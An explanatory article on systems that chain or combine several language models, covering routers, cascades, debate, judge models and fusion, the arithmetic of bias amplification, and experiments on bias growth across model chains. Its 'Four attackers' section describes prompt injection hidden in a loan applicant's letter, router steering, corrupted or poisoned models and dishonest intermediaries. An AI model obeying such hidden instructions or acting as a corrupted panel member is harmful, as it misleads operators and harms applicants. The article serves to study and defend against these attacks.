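# Bias amplification and security weaknesses in systems that chain several language models

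## How several language models are joined together, and where bias and attacks can enter

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Many products that look like one such model pass each request through several. One component picks the model that will answer, other models write drafts, and another model compares the drafts or merges them into a reply. When one model's output becomes part of the next model's input, the models form a chain. For example, Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots assistants choose a model for each task and can use more than one to finish it.

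Chaining language models raises concerns about bias and security. A systematic bias in one model's output, such as a harsher view of applicants from one ethnic group, may grow as later models build on it, an effect researchers call bias amplification. Someone who controls a single document or a single model may also be able to change the final output. How serious either problem is depends a good deal on how the models are connected, because the connections determine what each model receives and what it cannot check.

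### Why people combine models

The most obvious reason to combine models is cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) points out that a powerful model wastes money on easy questions while a small one fails on hard ones, so operators try to match each question to the cheapest model that can handle it. The software company Palantir says its routing tool cut computing costs by 97% in one case by moving work from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, according to *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* (潘), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Such savings can also disadvantage users. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped sending free users' harder questions to its stronger reasoning models, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

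Other operators pay more in the hope of a better answer. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models, offers a service in which several models answer the same question before one writes the reply. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* documentation says this costs roughly four to five times as much as a single answer and recommends it where a mistake would cost more than the extra calls.

Models are also combined because they have different specialised skills. The Japanese laboratory Sakana AI built a system that, in tests, sent mostly mathematics to GPT-5.5 and science to Google's Gemini. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that any single model underrepresents some kinds of data, skills and people, that single models often have a Western cultural outlook, and that one model will tend to reinforce majority opinions in its training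 data. They see combining models as a remedy for bias. Doing so can reduce bias in some systems and amplify it in others, depending largely on whether the models err in the same direction.

### A loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a bank uses several language models to handle small-business loans. A baker applies with a form, a year of bank statements and a letter from her accountant explaining that her income dropped for three months because she was on parental leave.

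A router, a component that decides which model handles a request, sends a forty-page loan file to a mid-priced model, which condenses it to one page. Two other models, from different companies, each read the summary and recommend approving or refusing the loan. An aggregator, the model that reads other models' answers and writes the final one, turns the two recommendations into a decision for a loan officer.

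| Stage | What it receives | What it can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The request, and facts about the available models such as price | How good the answer will be, since no answer exists yet |
| Summariser | The whole file | Whether another model would have read the file differently |
| Two assessors | The one-page summary | Whether the summary left out or changed anything |
| Aggregator | Two recommendations with reasons | Whether the assessors agree because of the file or because of the summary they shared |
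| Loan officer | A decision and a short explanation | Which facts dropped out on the way |

Suppose the summariser writes "irregular income" and omits the accountant's explanation. Both assessors mark the baker down, and the aggregator receives two refusals from two companies' models. Both refusals rest on the same omission, even though they look like independent opinions.

The bank could avoid this by giving every stage the whole file, but no layout is safest against every risk. With this one, the bank would pay for forty pages instead of one at each stage, and any hostile text in the file would reach every model directly.

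### Routers and cascades

Most routers are small classifiers. Moslem and Kelleher define a router as making a single decision before any model in the pool has written anything, so it has to rely on the request and what the operator already knows about the models. The router in GPT-5 considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent, such as the words "think hard about this", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a router in public beta that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). These signals are reasonable, but they depend partly on wording, so two bakers with the same finances could reach different models because only one of them writes fluent English.

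How does a router learn to choose? *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) sets out a standard recipe. The developers give a training question $x$ to every model $m_i$ in the pool, score the answers, and record the winner:

$$j = \arg\max_i \; \text{score}(m_i(x))$$

They then train the router to predict $j$ from the question alone. The router therefore learns the preferences of whoever or whatever did the scoring. Moslem and Kelleher describe RouteLLM, a well-known router whose developers trained it on human votes between pairs of answers and added labels from a language model. If the labeller preferred long answers, the router would learn to favour models that write long answers, and the router's code would not show why.

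In a cascade, by contrast, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model only if the first answer looks weak. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for combining models, which includes a cascade that judges an answer by how much probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This measure catches hesitation but not mistakes the model makes with confidence. If the cheap summariser drops the accountant's explanation and assigns high probability to every word of the shortened text, the cascade stops and the stronger model never receives the file. Cascades also attract deliberate attacks, which *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) studies.

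Routers and cascades work across separate models. *Towards Efficient Multi-LLM Inference* (Behera, Champati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them on that basis from a "mixture of experts", a single model that activates only some of its internal parts for each input.

### Chains, debate and judge models

The simplest chain joins two models. Microsoft's Researcher, which writes long reports from the web and a company's own files, has a Critique mode in which GPT drafts a report and Claude revises it (Microsoft, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*). In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, gauravanand (2026) writes that the reviewer should strengthen the report without becoming "a second author". This aim is sensible for quality, but it leaves the draft's agenda in place, so any framing the reviewer does not question passes into the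 final text.

In a debate, each model first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for a few rounds, until a model summarises the result. Only the first answers are independent. If the bank's assessors debated the baker's file, one assessor's phrase about irregular income would be part of the other's input from the second round on, so a unanimous refusal at the end would carry less information than two separate refusals at the start. Feng, Ding and colleagues list the spread of one model's errors to others as a known difficulty of every method in which models exchange text.

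A judge model scores, ranks or compares other models' answers. Researcher's other mode, Council, runs an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model on the same question, and a judge model then summarizes where their reports agree and differ. Council keeps both reports in full, so a reader who distrusts the judge can read them. OpenRouter's service relies more on the judge. A panel of up to eight models answers in parallel, the judge lists agreements, contradictions and gaps, and the model the customer called writes the final answer from that analysis. The analysis treats points that most of the panel agreed on as more reliable, which makes sense only to the extent that the panel's models don't make the same mistakes.

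By default, the panel consists of the latest Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini Pro, and the model that writes the final answer is also the judge. In one of the documentation's examples, the customer calls Claude Opus and changes nothing else, so Claude Opus is on the panel, judges the panel and writes the final answer.

### Fusion of text, next-token scores or weights

Fusion here means merging the contributions of several models into one answer, though *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM fusion" only for merging the models' internal parameters. Fusion in the broader sense can happen at three depths, and deeper merges leave less to inspect.

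Text is the shallowest level at which models can be joined. In LLM Blender, one of the 26 methods in *MoCo*, a ranking model orders the candidate answers and a second model merges the top few. The bank's aggregator does something similar with two recommendations. The bank can still read each recommendation afterwards if it keeps a copy.

Next-token fusion combines the models during text generation. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the system averages them. Suppose the next word must be "approve" or "refuse", and one model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 while another gives it 0.2. The average is 0.45, so "refuse" is more likely, at 0.55. A model that assigns extreme probabilities pulls the average further than one whose probabilities are closer to even, whether or not its confidence is justified. The models also need a common list of tokens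 or some way to translate between their lists. Chen and colleagues describe several methods, the most direct of which builds a combined dictionary from all the models' vocabularies.

Weight fusion merges the models themselves before anyone asks a question. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the simplest method averages them across $k$ models:

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

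Merging works only for models with the same architecture, and usually only for those adapted from the same starting model. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* that it fails for model families as different as LLaMA and Qwen. Merging produces a single model, so the loan officer has no separate recommendations to compare.

Real products mix all of these. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, offers a router that can select a cascade, a parallel panel with a judge, or a team of models with assigned roles, all behind one model name. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) presents this as a convenience, and it is one, but the bank's programmers would see only one reply and would have to look up the router's record of the request to learn how many models had handled the baker's file.

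### Two senses of bias

In this literature, "bias" refers to two different faults. Social bias means systematically favouring or disfavouring a group of people, such as when an assessor rates the same finances lower if the applicant's name suggests a particular ethnicity. A judge model's bias means systematically favouring features of an answer that are unrelated to its merit, such as its length or being first in the list. An aggregator that tends to favour the first recommendation has this second kind of bias even if it treats every social group alike.

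Social bias and a judge's bias both differ from random error because they push results in a consistent direction. A model that occasionally misreads a figure in a bank statement will hurt some applicants and help others, and over many files the mistakes tend to cancel. Testers can change only the name on the file to look for social bias, or only the order of the two recommendations to look for a judge's bias. Running the identical file again shows how much the answer varies by chance. Several models can also share a bias. Researchers call errors correlated when different models go wrong on the same items and in the same direction, and adding more such models does not make the mistakes cancel.

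An aggregator's preference for long answers can add to social bias. Suppose assessors write longer explanations when they refuse people with unusual paperwork, and many of those people are recent immigrants. An aggregator that prefers long answers would then refuse immigrants more often, without any reference to where they came from. Testing the aggregator alone for social bias could miss this.

### Four attackers

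An adversarial input is text that someone writes to make a system behave against the intent of its operator or user. Attackers can also use other methods, and the damage they can do depends on what they control.

An ordinary user is in the weakest position because they control only the request, but they can still steer a router that relies on its wording. An applicant might phrase a complicated application so that it looks routine, hoping for a cheaper model that is easier to mislead. A vandal might make every request look difficult so that the bank pays for its most expensive model each time. GPT-5 responded to "think hard about this" by design, and an attacker would be using the same mechanism.

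Someone who controls a document can attack the system without interacting with it directly. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model should only process. The accountant's letter, for example, might contain a line in white type on a white page instructing any AI that reads it to describe the applicant's income as stable. If the summariser follows the instruction, the assessors receive a false statement with no trace of the instruction, but if it copies the line, they receive the instruction as part of the bank's own summary. Web pages can also contain such instructions. In OpenRouter's service, both the panel and the judge can search the web, so a hostile page can enter at either stage.

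A third attacker controls a corrupted model, meaning a member of the system that someone has prompted, altered or trained to give wrong or harmful output. Such a model could come from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site where Chen and colleagues count more than 182,000 language models. If the bank downloaded a corrupted assessor from there, the aggregator would receive its recommendation in the same form as any other, and in a debate the other assessor would read it too. *MoCo* lists the effect of malicious models on combined systems among the questions still to study. Combining models can also be a defence, and some researchers average a large model's next-token probabilities with those of a small, trusted model to weaken the effect of poisoned training data.

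The last attacker runs, or has broken into, an intermediary, which is a service that forwards an application's requests to model providers and returns their answers. Cloudflare's *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane* explains that the company's gateway shows customers the exact prompts and responses of every request. vLLM's router holds the credentials for the models behind it. Customers want these functions, but the same functions could also let a dishonest intermediary read the baker's bank statements, rewrite a recommendation on its way to the aggregator, or answer with a cheaper model than the one the bank is paying for. OpenRouter's replies include a field naming the model that handled the request, but the intermediary delivers any such field, so a dishonest one could change the name.

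## Theory: when combining models magnifies an error and when it cancels it

A second or third model can enlarge the first one's error, pass it on unchanged or remove it. Fairly simple arithmetic predicts which to expect from a given layout. The toy models here use invented numbers to illustrate the mechanisms and don't describe any real system.

### Amplification factors

Anyone who says that a bias has grown needs a measure of the bias and a stage to compare with. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, write $\bar{B}_i$ for the average bias at stage $i$ over a set of test questions and define two amplification factors:

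$$\alpha_i = \frac{\bar{B}_i}{\bar{B}_{i-1}}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\bar{B}_i}{\bar{B}_0}$$

The stage-by-stage factor $\alpha_i$ compares the bias at a stage with the bias at the previous stage, and the total factor $\beta_i$ compares it with the bias at the starting stage. A value above 1 means the bias has grown. Stage factors multiply, so three stages that each add 10% give a total of about 1.33. In the experiments, the starting stage is the first model's output, so if the first model contributes all the bias and later models pass it on unchanged, the total factor is exactly 1.

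The choice of measure matters as much as the ratio. Li and colleagues have each model spread probability over three people described in a question, and their main measure is the Gini coefficient, which captures inequality. With three options, their formula reduces to the largest probability minus the smallest. A model that answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.4. If the next model answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score rises to 0.6, a factor of 1.5. (The paper's worked example gives 0.267 and 0.400 for these answers, apparently because it divides by a different constant, but the ratio is the same.)

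This coefficient does not measure the direction of bias. Models that leaned heavily towards the oldest person in one question and the youngest in the next would score high without favouring any age group overall. A rise in the coefficient means that answers became more lopsided, but finding out which group gained requires a separate count. Ratios can also make a small increase look large when the initial tilt is small. A tilt that grows from half a percentage point to two points has a factor of 4, while one that grows from 20 points to 30 has a factor of only 1.5 and affects far more people.

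### Repeated rewriting

Imagine a model that rewrites short comparisons of two loan applicants, one from group A and one from group B. If a text favours A, the rewrite still favours A with probability 0.95. If a text favours B, the rewrite favours A with probability 0.10. Writing $p_t$ for the share of texts that favour A after $t$ rewrites,

$$p_{t+1} = 0.95\,p_t + 0.10\,(1 - p_t)$$

| Rewrites | Share favouring A, from an even start | Share favouring A, from a 90% start |
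|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 71.3% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Both columns settle at two thirds because, at that share, as many texts switch away from A (5% of two thirds) as switch to it (10% of one third). *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the general rule for two states. If $a$ is the chance of switching to A and $b$ the chance of switching away, the share settles at $a/(a+b)$, and each step multiplies the remaining gap by $1-a-b$. Here that multiplier is 0.85, so four rewrites close slightly less than half of the gap.

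Measured as distance from an even split, the bias in the first column grows from 2.5 points after one rewrite to 8 after four, a factor of about 3.2. In the second column, it shrinks from 40 points to 28.8, a factor of 0.72. The model is the same in both, so the amplification factor depends on the starting material as well as the model.

Griffiths and Kalish studied how a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. Their learners are Bayesian, so each starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages, and updates it to a posterior using the speech it hears. The learner then picks a language at random according to the posterior and produces speech for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over enough generations, the probability that a learner picks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner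 heard. The prior acts at every step, while the original speech enters the chain only once. If a chain of language models behaved this way, a summary of the baker's file would drift with each rewrite towards describing the kind of applicant that is likely under the model's prior.

The proof assumes that all learners share one prior and one learning method, and that each sees only what its immediate predecessor produced. It also assumes that each learner knows how speech arises from a language, including how often speakers make mistakes, and samples from its posterior. The chain must also be able to get from any language to any other. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which uses such chains to find out what language models expect, cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

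*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theorem to models that train on their own output. It cites Ren and colleagues (2024) as proving that such training steadily amplifies prior biases, provided that learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Here, "amplifies" means that the prior's influence grows with every round, but the bias can still fall, as the second column shows.

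### What changes when the assumptions fail

Learners who choose the likeliest language instead of sampling can turn a slight prior preference into near-total dominance. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages in which the prior gives one of them 60%. If half of all utterances fit both languages equally well and speakers make errors 5% of the time, sampling learners settle at 60%. The formula for learners who choose the likeliest language gives about 95%, and it gives the same result for any prior preference between 50% and 95%.

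Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a larger effect in a model with 256 possible languages, four of them completely regular. The prior gave those four a combined probability of 2.3%. When each learner heard ten examples and chose the most likely language, their combined probability rose to 58%. With three examples, it rose to 84%. The less information passes from one stage to the next, the more the learner's prior influences the result. By analogy, the next model's expectations should affect the baker more if that model reads a one-page summary instead of the full forty pages.

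In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) tested whether language models sample their predictions or choose a best estimate. They told models how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked them to predict the number in 100. They then simulated ten new flips from each prediction and repeated the question. GPT-4o-mini mostly scaled up the proportion it saw, even at a randomness setting that should have produced varied answers. A chain that does this ends at all heads or all tails, with probabilities set by the starting proportion, so a start of three heads in ten leads to all heads 30% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around one half from any start. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy instead, every model they tested, including GPT-4o-mini, reached much the same distribution whatever the starting age. A model can therefore fit the sampling theory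 on one task but not another, though these results cover only two tasks and models from 2024.

A chain may also have no single resting point. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase a sentence 50 times, each time working only from the previous version. When the models always took the likeliest next token, the text soon stopped changing or began to cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "begin" and "start". With random sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences for longer. The paper also cites a standard inequality from information theory, which shows that passing two different starting distributions through the same rewriting step can make them harder to tell apart but never easier. This limit applied to the bank's assessors, who saw only the summary.

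Treating a repeated judgement as independent evidence can also magnify a bias. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) models a jury in which each juror sees the previous juror's vote. All the jurors have heard the same trial and lean 60% towards the plaintiff, but each treats the previous vote as independent information that is right 90% of the time. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. The jurors sample from their posteriors as the theorem requires, but they count the trial evidence twice. An aggregator could make a similar mistake by treating two refusals based on the same faulty summary as independent.

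In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) fit a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its toxicity, from the same property of the first. The line gives an "attractor", the position towards which texts move, and the strength of that pull on a scale from 0 to 1. In the toy model this line is exact. After four rewrites its slope is 0.52, so about half of any difference between two starting points remains. This approach needs fewer assumptions than the Bayesian one because it does not depend on whether models have priors, but a straight line would misdescribe a chain with two separate attractors.

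### Averaging and voting

Models that work side by side follow different arithmetic. Suppose $n$ assessors score the same file. Each has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared scatter of its scores, and any two assessors' errors have correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$, divided by $n^2$:

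$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With five models, the variance falls to 20% of a single model's at $r = 0$ but only to 84% at $r = 0.8$. A hundred models at $r = 0.8$ would still leave just over 80%, because adding models cannot reduce the fraction below $r$. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a correlation of about 0.65 between different companies' models rating résumés. At that correlation, combining five models would leave 72% of a single model's variance.

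A bias that every assessor shares does not appear in the formula, and averaging does not reduce it. If all five assessors score group B four points too low, so does their average. Averaging can even make the effect on decisions worse. Suppose each score also varies randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten points, and two equally creditworthy applicants are compared, one from each group. A single assessor scores the group B applicant lower about 61% of the time. Averaging five assessors whose random errors are independent cuts the standard deviation to about 4.5 points and raises that figure to about 74%, because the bias stays the same while there is less random variation to offset it.

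Majority voting has the same double edge. If five independent models are each right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} q^j (1-q)^{5-j}$$

At $q = 0.8$ this comes to about 94%, which is the usual argument for asking several models. But voting amplifies whichever answer each model gives more than half the time, including a biased or wrong one. If each model, shown two equal applicants, picks the one from group A 60% of the time, then by the same formula the majority picks A 68% of the time. If each model reads an unusual file correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time.

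Correlation also weakens the benefit here, by an amount that depends on how the errors overlap. If all five models give one common answer in 80% of cases and vote independently in the rest, the majority is right about 83% of the time, barely better than one model.

For a rejected applicant, the chance that every model fails on the same person may be what matters. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that this chance shrinks exponentially as models are added, if each learns from its own independent data. Five such models that each fail on a given person with probability 0.2 would all do so about three times in 10,000. Shared data can remove that protection. If a group makes up one in 1,000 applicants and all the models learn from the same 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the records contain nobody from the group. Every model may then reject the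 group's qualified members, however many models are used. With 5,000 records, the chance that the group is missing falls to 0.7%. The paper also proves that rerunning certain stable learning methods on the same data can help, but only when the failure comes from the randomness of training and the records are adequate.

### Many decision-makers sharing one algorithm

The baker could apply to another bank, but how much that helps depends on whether the second bank uses the same model. Researchers call the shared use of one model algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether sharing an accurate algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions, apart from its effect on individuals who face the same refusal everywhere.

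In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list, whose mistakes have already affected the first firm. A fresh ranking, even a slightly less accurate one, gives the second firm another chance to find a good candidate whom the list put too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee that makes one appointment and then meets the next day to rank the remaining candidates afresh.

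They prove that the shared algorithm can leave both firms worse off if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is some algorithm more accurate than the humans that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

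The loss from sharing a ranking can be small. In one example with three candidates, it is about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference to welfare, and in some cases with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

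Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total result is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses its advice selfishly. (This Kleinberg is Robert; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) The proof assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no fixed limit. Systematic bias, unlike random error, may violate this condition. If every lender's summariser dropped explanations of parental leave, sound applicants like the baker could rank below weaker ones more often than not, so the result would not cover them.

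### The influence of one corrupted model

Suppose one model in a pool of five is corrupted, and a router sends each request to a single model. The corrupted model fully controls the answers to the requests it receives and has no effect on the others. If the router distributes requests evenly and at random, the corrupted model receives a fifth of them. An attacker who can steer particular requests to that model controls the answers to all of them, so the one-fifth average is a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack.

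Averaging gives each of $n$ models a fixed $1/n$ share, so with scores between 0 and 1, one model in five can move the average by at most 0.2. But if four uncorrupted models give "approve" a probability of 0.6 and the corrupted one gives it 0, the average is 0.48, which is enough to flip the decision. Without a cap on scores, one model could move the average to any value. In a majority vote, one model that always votes wrongly lowers the accuracy of the earlier panel from 94% to 82%, and two lower it to 51%.

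Debate can increase a corrupted model's influence well beyond its fixed share. Suppose that after each round the four honest models adopt the average of all five opinions, while the corrupted model stays at 0. The honest models' support for approval falls from 0.6 to 0.48, then 0.38, then 0.31. After three rounds the corrupted model has removed about half of that support, and with enough rounds it would remove nearly all of it.

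Navarro and colleagues found that stubborn jurors have the same advantage in simulations with no attacker. In a second version of their jury, half the jurors followed the previous vote closely and leaned 60% towards the plaintiff, while the other half ignored it and leaned 40% towards the plaintiff. In the long run, 43% of votes went to the plaintiff, below the 50% average of the jurors' own opinions. A corrupted model designed never to revise its answer has the same advantage.

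No comparable limit applies to an aggregator that reads free text. It might discard the corrupted answer entirely or accept it over four honest ones, and the layout alone does not determine which. The corrupted model can invent evidence, attack the other answers or insert an instruction, and no numerical cap limits the effect of these. Influence is also hard to bound when weights are merged, because each model contributes a fixed share of the merged parameters but behaviour does not change in proportion to parameters.

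### Predictions and doubtful assumptions

In a chain of identical models, the first few rewrites should change a bias the most, and chains that start from opposite extremes should converge. A panel should improve quickly as the first few members are added, then level off at a point set by how correlated the members are. If the members share a bias, the panel's decisions may be more one-sided than those of any member. A corrupted model should matter most in near ties, in long debates and wherever an aggregator reads free text.

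Real systems break the assumptions in several ways. Stages often use different models or instructions, as when Claude revises GPT's draft in Microsoft's Researcher, so there may be no common preference to converge on. Most chains are also short, so how fast the output drifts matters more than where it would eventually settle. The correlation between models' errors can vary between groups of applicants. A panel of models might make unrelated mistakes on ordinary applications but the same mistakes on those that mention parental leave, and attackers can deliberately look for such cases.

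The largest departure may be that later models can often see the original material. In the rewriting example, suppose each stage consulted the file and restored an even balance in 30% of cases. The share favouring A would then settle at about 54% instead of 67%, so even occasional checking removes most of the drift. But in the chains that Li and colleagues tested, each model rereads both the original question and all the earlier reasoning. Rereading the question should limit drift, but rereading the reasoning could lead models to count the same evidence several times, as the jurors did. Theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

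## Experiments on chains in which no bias was planted

Li and colleagues tested whether answers still drift when each model can reread the original question. They ran chains of four models in two versions. Besides the question, each model read the reasoning of every earlier model in one version and only the previous model's opinion in the other. With DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, answers still grew more lopsided in both versions, and more so when models saw all the earlier reasoning.

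In these experiments, the researchers neither told any model to favour a particular group nor altered any model, so any bias had to come from the models themselves, the questions or the general instructions.

### Seventy choices among three people

The questions come from a benchmark that Anthropic published in 2023, which asks yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Current models nearly always say yes, whoever the person is, which leaves little to measure. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote 70 scenarios so that three people of different ages, genders and races compete in each. Their names often hint at their race. The 210 profiles are split equally among men, women and non-binary people, with ages from the twenties to over 100.

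Each model gave probabilities for the three people and wrote a reason, which the next model read. In the simplest design, four copies of one model worked in a row with identical instructions. Other designs gave the four copies different professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer, merchant), different functions (judge, analyst, reviewer, summariser) or a mixture. Li and colleagues also varied how the models were connected. In the "spindle" layout, a judge passes its reasoning to a doctor and an engineer, a summariser combines all three views, a lawyer and a merchant respond to the summary, and a second summariser gives the final answer.

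The published scores fit the version of the Gini coefficient in the paper's worked example, so multiplying a score by 1.5 gives the gap in probability between the most and least favoured person.

| Model | First score, identical copies | Fourth score, identical copies | Factor, identical copies | Factor, four functions | Factor, spindle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.93 |
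| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 | 2.03 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.50 |

The chains of identical copies give the cleanest evidence, because the models in them differ only in what they read. Scores rose by between 22% and 65% for seven of the eight models. When the roles differ, the first and last models also have different instructions, so the factor combines the effects of the chain and the role. For example, the judge's instructions describe it as excelling at "fair and unbiased judgments", which may have lowered the starting score.

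Gemini 1.5 Pro is the exception, and its results fit the theory of repeated rewriting rather well. With identical copies, its score started high and fell. In the chain of functions, its score started at 0.082 as a judge and rose to 0.128. Across the seven basic layouts, its first score ranged from 0.074 to 0.154, but its last was always between 0.11 and 0.14. This looks more like movement towards a stable level than steady growth, although the roles changed along with the starting scores.

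In longer systems, too, bias grows more slowly in the later stages. Li and colleagues linked four groups of models in sequence, connecting every model in a group to those in the next. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.067 to 0.160 and GLM-4v's from 0.140 to 0.358. For all four models tested this way, the first group accounted for more than half of the total rise.

In the paper's own scores, the spindle has the largest amplification factor for six of the eight models, yet the paper concludes that full connection often produces the most amplification. The spindle's higher factors may be due to its extra length, since it has two summarising steps where the other layouts have one.

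### Reviewers and mixed models

In the chain of functions, the third model had instructions to evaluate the quality of the earlier analyses, which helped temporarily. Scores dropped at that step for six of the eight models, and for three of those they fell below the score of the first model in the chain. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.147 after the analyst to 0.091 after the reviewer, then back to 0.148 after the summariser. Scores rose at this last step for every model. The summariser had to combine the earlier views and add its own assessment, so its input still included the analyst's lopsided reasoning. Ending the chain at the reviewer might have preserved some of the gain, but not for every model, because the reviewer made GLM-4v's answers more lopsided.

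Using different models did not prevent the score from rising either. In a fully connected system of GPT-4o-mini models, the average score after four iterations was 2.04 times the starting score. The ratio was 1.20 for a system of DeepSeek-R1 models and 1.44 for a mixture of the two. In all three systems, at least a third of the increase came in the first iteration.

These amplification factors would mislead anyone choosing between the models, because DeepSeek-R1 has the smaller factor but would still give more lopsided answers. As a judge at the start of a chain, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.26 and 0.28 in the various layouts, against 0.08 to 0.09 for GPT-4o-mini. Applying the factors to those scores gives about 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 after four iterations and about 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini.

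### Decisive answers and unfair ones

The Gini coefficient measures how decisive an answer is, so a model that becomes surer of a good choice scores the same as one that becomes surer of a prejudiced choice. In one published transcript, Qwen-Max models decide which of three people, aged 50, 80 and 90, should receive a kidney. The first model gives the 50-year-old a probability of 0.8 and the last gives 0.9, and both argue that a younger patient is likely to benefit for longer. The score counts this whole preference as bias, although reasonable people disagree about using age this way and doctors do consider expected benefit when organs are scarce.

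In other scenarios, it is unclear who benefits. One concerns whether a website should permanently suspend a member's account, but the models must then choose which of three members to "prioritize". DeepSeek-R1's probability for a 100-year-old woman with a Hispanic name rises from 0.5 to 0.7 along the chain. The model describes her case as the most ethically complex but does not make clear whether priority would protect her account or close it.

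The candidates also differ in ways unrelated to age, gender or race. In a hiring scenario, only one of the three candidates has launched a diversity initiative, and the GPT-4o models cite it as a main reason for preferring that candidate. Another candidate has "100 years of experience", which the models treat as a probable error. Some of the measured preference therefore reflects flaws in the questions.

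Small scores need careful interpretation because models in the transcripts mostly answer in tenths, which cannot give three equal shares. The nearest they can get is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which scores 0.067. As a judge, GPT-4o began with average scores between 0.060 and 0.070 in most layouts, about what it would get by trying to split evenly every time. Its factor of 2.03 in the chain of functions means that the average gap between the most and least favoured person grew from 9 to 18 percentage points. That is a real change, but "doubling the bias" describes it poorly because there was almost no bias to begin with. The paper's tables also give averages without margins of error.

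A higher score can also leave the decision unchanged. Li and colleagues print five complete four-model transcripts, and in each one the last model gives the highest probability to the same person as the first. An organisation that picked the top candidate would have made the same five decisions after one model as after four. The chain would matter more if the organisation used the probabilities themselves, for example by approving a loan automatically above 0.8 and sending it to a person below that. A fall in the score can also mean little. In one transcript, about choosing someone for a date, the last model returns to nearly equal probabilities, but its stated reason discusses an unrelated insurance claim for water damage.

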